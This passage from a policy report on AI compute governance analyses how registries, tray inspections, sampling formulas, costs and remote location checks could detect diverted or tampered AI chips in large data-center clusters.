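A registry makes it harder for an operator to hide chips. Fist and Grunewald's version would require owners to report when they resell, destroy or lose a chip. Inspectors could then check the totals. Suppose a cluster starts the year with 100,000 chips and receives 5,000 replacements, while the operator returns 4,600 chips and destroys 380 in front of witnesses. The site should then have 100,020 chips, including those in storerooms. If inspectors count only 100,000, the operator has to explain where the other 20 went.

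The operator might leave a dead chip in its rack and list it as installed so that the totals still match. Regular challenges would expose this, because the chip would stop responding. The rules could treat any chip that hasn't responded for a month as failed, and require the operator to return it or present it for inspection within another month.

Even honest operators make mistakes in their records, so a small mismatch shouldn't count as proof of cheating. Wen and colleagues mention that repairs were occasionally recorded wrongly in Google's data. Technicians may also move a working GPU from one damaged machine to another, so the registry should track individual chips, not just trays.

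Registering new parts should be quick. In the South Korean cluster, nobody renewed the software licenses after a hardware replacement, so the affected machines couldn't rejoin the training job, which needed 60 machines and failed to restart for hours. Requiring an inspecting body to approve every replacement before use would risk causing the same problem. It would be better to allow the part into use immediately, with the paperwork completed within a day or two.

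Matching the totals finds missing chips, but it can't reveal an altered chip that keeps working. Only examining installed trays can do that.

### Checking replacements before they go in

Inspectors could examine replacement parts in the storeroom without affecting the cluster. They could X-ray a board, check its firmware and record each chip's timing pattern, then seal the tray once a technician has fitted the part. This would give later inspectors a trustworthy record to compare against. The checks would also appeal to honest operators, because they would catch alterations made between the factory and the data center.

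However, inspecting only replacement chips covers the cluster very slowly. At a 5 percent annual failure rate, only about 23 percent of the positions in the cluster would hold an inspected chip after five years, when the operator may already be replacing the whole cluster. At 1 percent, the share would be about 5 percent. The inspecting body would learn much more about the cluster by inspecting a sample of the original delivery, provided it is involved early enough. Checking replacements would then stop the operator from using repairs to bring in altered chips.

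### When the operator destroys its failed parts

Some operators keep their failed parts, and Nvidia offers a service that lets customers with sensitive data do so legitimately. Google designs TPUs for its own data centers, so it has no outside chip designer to return failed ones to.

Destroying a chip also destroys any evidence of tampering, and an operator that shreds all its failed boards has an excuse for never returning an altered one. Banning shredding would be hard to justify, so the rules should let inspectors examine some of the boards first. The operator could collect a month's worth of failed boards in a sealed container. Before inspectors start, the operator could remove any parts on an agreed list of components that hold customer data. Inspectors would then draw a few boards at random, photograph and X-ray them on site, and watch the whole batch being shredded.

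The inspectors also need to confirm that the scrap is what the operator says it is, because the operator could shred a cheap replica and keep or sell the real chip. An X-ray taken before shredding would easily show whether the package contains the right pieces of silicon, but checking this afterward is close to impossible.

### Repairs outside the maker's control

Owners also need a reason to send chips back. Once a warranty ends, a cheap local repair may be more attractive than a return. *DumpsterCluster* notes that owners of second-hand GPUs get no support from the vendor, and must learn to repair the chips themselves or accept replacing more of them. A system based on returns would therefore provide fewer chances to inspect a chip as it ages.

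In China, a trade has grown up in repairing advanced Nvidia chips that can't be returned to the company. Reuters reported in July 2025 (via BNN Bloomberg) that about a dozen small companies were doing this work, mainly on H100s and A100s. The United States banned sales of both to China in 2022, and Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips there. Chinese law doesn't prohibit the repairs.

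One company in Shenzhen said it repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room for 256 servers. It charged about $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU. Another company said it could repair up to 200 a month for about 10 percent of a chip's original price. Their services included diagnosing and repairing circuit boards and GPU memory, and replacing broken parts. Customers evidently found the repairs worthwhile, although Nvidia said that using restricted products without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

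The number of restricted chips in China is hard to estimate from these figures. At full capacity, the two companies would repair 8,400 chips a year. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, which would imply roughly 17,000 to 42,000 chips in use. At Fist and Grunewald's 5 percent failure rate, the same repairs would imply 168,000. Some of the A100s may also have arrived legally, since they were on sale for more than two years before the ban. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes still obtained at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, which it considers almost certainly an undercount.

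The repair trade creates a second problem for inspectors, because an honest repair can look like tampering. A board that has been through one of these workshops may have fresh solder, memory from another GPU and components that don't match the maker's photographs. The workshops also have much of the equipment and skill needed to tamper with a board. If an agreement covered such chips, inspectors would need repair records from the workshops, with photographs of each board before and after the work. Those records may not exist for boards repaired before the agreement, so inspectors would have to examine each of those boards and record its condition as a baseline. Tampering done before that examination could pass as an old repair.

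## How many inspections operators could tolerate

An inspection regime has to examine enough chips to catch a cheater, but not so many that operators refuse to take part. Simple arithmetic gives the minimum, but the maximum is harder to estimate because no one seems to have published a survey of what operators would accept. The maximum depends mostly on when inspectors open the trays and who the inspectors are.

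### How large a sample has to be

Suppose an operator has altered a share f of its chips, and inspectors pick chips at random. Each chip they pick has a probability of 1 − f of being genuine. If they pick n chips, the probability that all of them are genuine is (1 − f)ⁿ. To have confidence p of finding at least one altered chip, inspectors need that probability to fall to 1 − p:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 1 − p

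Taking logarithms of both sides gives the sample size:

**n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)**

Inspectors need to check 229 chips to have a 90 percent chance of catching an operator that has altered 1 percent of its chips. They need to check 298 for a 95 percent chance and 458 for a 99 percent chance. Checking only 69 gives them a 50 percent chance, which might be enough to deter an operator that would lose its supply of new chips if caught.

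The formula assumes that inspectors always recognize an altered chip when they examine one. If they recognize only half of them, f is effectively half as large, and the sample grows from 229 to 459. If the change is inside the silicon and inspectors look only at the boards, no sample is large enough to detect it.

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the cluster, so 229 is about right for 100,000 chips or for a million. This makes inspection much harder on small sites. A site with only 1,000 trays would have to open about 205 of them, a fifth of the total, to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of ten altered trays. (The formula's 229 is slightly too high here because inspectors don't examine the same tray twice.) Inspectors could pool small sites and sample them as a group, but they would learn less about each one.

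### One chip in 2,000

Fist and Grunewald use this formula in their CNAS working paper on smuggling. They assumed a world stock of 1 million export-controlled chips in 2023 and wanted to detect the smuggling of 10,000 of them, enough for a large training cluster. Detecting a loss of 1 percent with 90 percent confidence takes a sample of 229 chips. They wanted that confidence within any six-month period, which doubles the number to about 460 a year. Rounded up to 500, this is one chip in 2,000 each year.

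The inspection rate stays at one chip in 2,000 as the stock grows, because the target stays at 10,000 chips. With 10 million chips in the world, 10,000 is 0.1 percent of the stock, and the program needs about ten times as many inspections as it would with 1 million chips.

Fist and Grunewald estimate the yearly cost at $10.92 million:

- $9.9 million for 33 staff at $300,000 each, including overheads. Three would work centrally and one in each of 30 US Commercial Service offices abroad.
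- $800,000 for a reserve of 100 replacement chips, at $40,000 each, spread over five years.
- $120,000 for cameras and scanners.
- $100,000 for 500 inspections at $200 each. The items they list for each inspection (shipping the chip, shipping a replacement and staff time) add up to only $150, but the difference hardly matters.

Nearly all of this is fixed, so the cost per inspection depends on how busy the offices are.

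| Inspections a year | Total cost | Cost per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $10.9 million | About $21,800 |
| 5,000 | $11.8 million | About $2,400 |
| 30,000, the offices' full capacity | $16.8 million | About $560 |

The last row applies their $200 figure to a full workload. Their summary gives $10–12 million for a program "able to inspect" 30,000 chips, which covers the capacity to inspect that many but not the cost of inspecting them all.

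Inspecting one in 2,000 chips a year is reasonable for finding a smuggling ring somewhere in the world, but too low for finding tampering in one cluster. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, inspectors would check 50 a year. If the operator had altered 1,000 chips at random, inspectors would have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of them that year.

### From cards to trays

The low cost depends on owners mailing in single chips. In 2023 that was plausible for some products. Fist and Grunewald took their A100 failure rates from the specifications of a plug-in card, which a technician can pull out of a server and put in a padded box. They budgeted $50 for shipping and less than ten minutes of staff time for an official to photograph the chip to look for tampering and plug it into a scanner to read its identity.

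A GPU in a GB300 rack can't travel this way, because the whole 29-kilogram tray has to go with it. The tray also needs liquid cooling and a 50-volt supply, so an embassy office couldn't simply plug it in. The reserve stock would also cost more. If a tray is worth at least $100,000, 100 spare trays would cost at least $10 million, or $2 million a year over five years.

Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, rejected mail-in inspections as not secure enough, even for cards. Tavenner reports this in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with one of the researchers. Their objection is even stronger when inspectors are looking for tampering.

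So inspectors have to go to the trays. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 25,000 four-chip trays. If the operator has altered every chip in 1 percent of the trays, inspectors need to open 229 trays, which hold 916 chips. That is an inspection rate of about 0.9 percent. (If the same number of altered chips were scattered at random, 58 trays would be enough.)

### Fitting 229 trays into a year

A cluster of 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, worth about $9.5 billion at the B300 rental price used earlier. The table shows how much of that time inspections would take under five schedules if one synchronous training job fills the cluster. Each restart takes ten minutes, the time Salpekar and colleagues measured at this scale. In every schedule except the two-hour halt, each inspected tray is out of service for six hours, including testing.

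| Schedule | Chip-hours lost | Share of the year | Value | Teams needed at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate stop for each tray, with spares ready | 3.8 million | 0.44% | $41 million | 1 |
| One two-hour halt for all trays | 200,000 | 0.02% | $2.2 million | 229 |
| One halt for the full six hours, without spares | 617,000 | 0.07% | $6.7 million | 229 |
| Twelve monthly stops, with spares ready | 206,000 | 0.02% | $2.2 million | 3, for about three days a month |
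| During stops that failures cause anyway, with spares ready | 5,500 | 0.0006% | $60,000 | 1 |

Stopping the job separately for each tray is a bad idea. If each restart also lost half an hour of full-speed work, as in Reflection's smaller run, the loss would rise to about 15 million, or 1.7 percent, of the year's chip-hours.

A single two-hour halt uses up much less chip time but requires an impractical number of people. One team can open and look over one tray in two hours, so the site would need 229 teams at once. Even that schedule is optimistic, because it leaves no time to test the trays before they return to service. Allowing the full six hours triples the lost chip time and doesn't reduce the number of teams.

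Spare trays let inspectors work through the removed trays over the next few days instead of hurrying. With monthly visits, they would examine about 19 trays each time. Trays waiting for inspection can sit idle for longer than six hours, but 19 trays waiting for three days lose only about 5,500 chip-hours, far fewer than one restart does.

Waiting for a failure before inspecting a tray costs the least. If inspectors examined about four trays a week this way, one team could keep up, and the lost chip time would be worth less than one tray.

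Operators could probably tolerate any of these schedules if lost time were the only issue. Even 0.44 percent is small compared with the time large training runs already lose to failures. But $41 million could fund a long fight with a regulator, and operators would be right to ask why inspectors couldn't wait for the next failure.

### Looking for fewer altered trays

Halving the share of altered trays roughly doubles the sample needed. The next table gives the sample sizes for 90 percent confidence in the same cluster. The last column assumes that a pair of inspectors can examine two trays a day, which is a full day's work if they look under the cold plates.

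| Share altered | Altered trays | Trays to examine | Time lost with a separate stop for each | Working days for one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,250 | 45 | 0.09% | 23 |
| 1% | 250 | 229 | 0.44% | 115 |
| 0.5% | 125 | 459 | 0.9% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 25 | 2,301 | 4.4% | 1,151 |

To find 25 altered trays among 25,000, inspectors would have to open about 2,200 trays a year, or about 9 percent of the cluster, without drawing any tray twice. If they did this during existing stops, the cluster would lose only about 55,000 chip-hours. But five pairs of inspectors would have to work at the site all year, and the operator's technicians would handle about 44 extra trays a week.

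Whether this is worth doing depends on what someone could do with 100 altered chips. That is far too few to train a leading model, so an agreement about large training runs could safely ignore them. It might be enough to run a stolen model, or to test a tampering method before using it on more chips. The inspecting body should decide how many altered chips would matter before it chooses a rate. A rule such as "inspect 1 percent" gives very different protection at different sites, because it would mean inspecting 250 trays in this cluster but only ten at a site with 1,000 trays.

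The chance of detection also depends on how long alterations stay in place. If inspectors spread 229 tray inspections evenly over a year, an operator that alters 1 percent of its trays for only three months has a 56 percent chance of avoiding detection. Leaving the alterations in place is much riskier for the operator, because inspectors draw a new sample every week.

### Inspectors' time

For inspections done during existing stops, the main limit is the number of inspectors. Suppose a program covers 20 clusters of 100,000 chips each, with monthly visits, and inspectors open 229 trays a year at each cluster. If each pair of inspectors opens two trays a day, the 4,580 trays would take 4,580 inspector-days a year. If a team of six makes each of the 240 visits and spends two days traveling per visit, travel adds 2,880 inspector-days. At 220 working days a year, the program would need about 34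 inspectors.

At Fist and Grunewald's $300,000 per employee, that comes to about $10 million a year, excluding flights, equipment and support staff. This is close to the price of their mail-in program, but the examination is much more thorough and covers only 2 million chips. The inspecting body could save much of the travel time by stationing a pair near two or three large clusters.

Thirty-four specialists is a small number for a government, but they would be a large addition to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency most likely to need them. The bureau carried out about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021, covering every kind of controlled product, according to Fist and Grunewald. About nine-tenths of those checks took place after delivery. The 240 cluster visits would equal nearly a quarter of all the checks made that year, and each would take a team several days.

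Avellar writes that as of July 2026 the Bureau was struggling to carry out even its existing checks, largely because of a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the Bureau in fiscal year 2027. A $10 million inspection program would take just over 2 percent of that, but Avellar doesn't expect the money to close the Bureau's existing gaps, so inspections would compete with many other needs for funding. Avellar therefore favors methods that rely on private companies and don't require many more government staff.

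Fist and Grunewald suggest sharing the work with other governments. They name nine places, including Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, that could run their own end-use checks with American training. This would put inspectors closer to the chips. But a government that has spent years attracting data centers may be reluctant to find problems in them, so the Bureau would want to repeat some of the checks itself.

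The workload is also growing quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. The number of chips grows more slowly because each new generation is faster. If speed per chip rose by a factor of 1.5 a year, for example, the number of chips would still more than double annually. A program that examined a fixed share of chips would then need to double its staff every year. The workload of a program that examined a fixed number of trays per cluster would grow only as fast as the number of clusters, which is another reason to set the sample by the formula.

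### Why location checks look cheaper

People who have compared the costs of physical visits and remote checks mostly prefer remote checks. The most detailed comparison, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, September 2026), judges each way of locating a chip by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and "ping" checks, which time a chip's replies to trusted servers, met all four criteria. Video tours, inventory software, satellite positioning and mail-in inspections all fell short on security.

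CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Pings found at least as many chips per dollar as visits in every scenario, Tavenner reports. In its cost comparison, CSET concludes that the best system would probably use pings, supplemented by small numbers of physical inspections, mainly to follow up leads.

Pings cost far less per chip than physical inspections. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a higher IAPS figure of $2.5–12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. A demonstration on H100 chips used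 rented Google servers, so the true cost may be nearer the bottom of that range. Even $12.5 million would pay for repeated checks on every connected chip, while Fist and Grunewald's program would cost almost as much to inspect 500 chips.

Pings might also have exposed the replica servers in the Super Micro case much sooner, because a replica with no working chip can't reply. Avellar notes that pings work less well for chips in transit or storage, which aren't connected to anything. If a warehouse is full of servers that don't reply, someone should visit it.

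Avellar, whose report IAPS published, likewise thinks on-site inspections suit high-risk exports better than routine use. High-risk sites could include those that keep their chips off the internet for security. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says such sites could comply with it through on-site audits.

However, CSET and IAPS are both concerned with where chips are, and neither comparison measures how well visits detect tampering. Counting diverted chips per dollar excludes any altered chips inspectors find that were never moved, so the result doesn't show that opening trays is poor value.

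Pings also fail if somebody has stolen a chip's key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by a physical fingerprint instead, and their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. Until such a method works on large clusters, somebody has to look for stolen keys in person. A modest number of tray examinations would therefore make the cheap remote checks more trustworthy.

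### A tolerable rate for each depth

The ranges below are estimates based on the arithmetic above and the published restart times and failure rates. No operator has agreed to them. The estimates assume domestic inspectors, random draws, spare trays, and an operator that can wait for a failure before removing a tray.

| Depth | Tolerable inspection rate per year | In a 100,000-chip cluster | Main limit |
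|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-rack check by signed challenge | 100%, repeated weekly or daily | Every chip | Whether the operator has set the chips up to answer |
| Closed-rack check by watching a machine run a test | 1–5% | 250–1,250 trays | Escorts and interruptions |
| Open-tray examination | 0.5–3% | 125–750 trays | Technicians' and inspectors' time |
| Laboratory examination | 0.002–0.02% | 2–20 chips | Laboratory capacity |

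The range for open trays comes from comparing inspections with ordinary repairs. At a 5 percent failure rate, technicians in this cluster would deal with about 96 failed chips a week. Opening 125 trays a year would add two to three trays a week, which they would hardly notice. Opening 750 would add about 14 a week, or 15 percent more work. If the replacement rate is only 1 percent, as some of the newer data suggest, those 14 trays would increase their work by about 75 percent, and the operator would probably have to hire more technicians. If more than 3 percent of trays were opened each year, inspections could easily become a bigger job than repairs.

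Those rates give useful protection. If the operator has altered 1 percent of its trays, opening 125 gives inspectors about a 72 percent chance of finding at least one altered tray, and opening 750 makes it almost certain. If the operator has altered only 0.1 percent, opening 750 still gives them about an even chance.

The laboratory rate is low because laboratory capacity is limited. An operator with spare trays could give up 50 a year with little disruption, but a laboratory that can image a few hundred chips a year has to divide that capacity among many clusters. Imaging 20 randomly chosen chips gives only about an 18 percent chance of catching an operator that has altered 1 percent of its chips, so the laboratory's time is better spent on suspicious chips.

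Several things could change these ranges, most obviously who pays. A resident pair of inspectors would cost about $600,000 a year. Lost chip time would add $60,000, and two ruined trays perhaps $200,000 or more. With technicians' wages, a program of 229 trays might cost about $1 million. That is $10 per chip, less than the price of renting the chip for an hour, so a small fee on every installed chip would cover it. If each operator hired its own auditor, the total might be similar, but operators would have a reason to choose the quickest and most lenient one. An agency that paid for everything would avoid that problem, but its budget would limit how many inspections it could do.

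The chipmaker may end up paying for some visits. Nvidia announced in late November 2026 that it was expanding its oversight of how customers sell, deploy and access its technology. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia will send inspectors to check on site for diversion. These visits would again check only where the chips are, but they would get overseas operators used to having outsiders in the data hall. Like the chipmaker's repair technicians, though, the inspectors would be checking their employer's own customers, and Nvidia has little to gain from embarrassing a large customer.

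Short notice matters less to an operator than a demand to open trays immediately. If inspectors arrive unannounced but seal the trays and wait to open them, the rates in the table still hold. If they insist on stopping the job during every visit, monthly visits would cost about $2.2 million a year in this cluster, or nearly $9 million if the run is slow to recover. An operator might accept that, but weekly visits on the same terms would cost more than four times as much, and most operators would fight them.

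The limit also depends heavily on what the chips are doing. In a cluster used only for inference, 3 percent or more should be tolerable at any time of year. If a cluster trains one model on every chip and keeps no spares, a single six-hour inspection would halt the whole run, so one visit a year may be the limit until the site buys spares. Inspectors should examine as many trays on that visit as their staffing allows.

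Foreign inspectors would probably have to accept a lower inspection rate. The host has to vet them, escort them and hide more from them, and it will expect the same access to the other side's clusters. For rivals, inspecting 0.25 percent of trays a year, or about 62 trays, might be more realistic at first. That gives a 46 percent chance of catching an operator that has altered 1 percent of its trays, rising to about 71 percent if the alterations stay in place for two years.

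The country that sells the chips has some leverage, but it shrinks after delivery. The United States now allows Chinese companies to buy H200 chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that the controls will depend on how credibly someone can audit the chips once they are in China, where American leverage is limited. Some researchers estimate that the policy would allow sales of almost 1 million H200s. Even inspecting one chip in 2,000 each year would mean about 500 inspections a year in China, half as many as the Bureau's end-use checks worldwide in 2021. Officials could ask for those visits as a condition of the next shipment, but a buyer that no longer needs another shipment can refuse.
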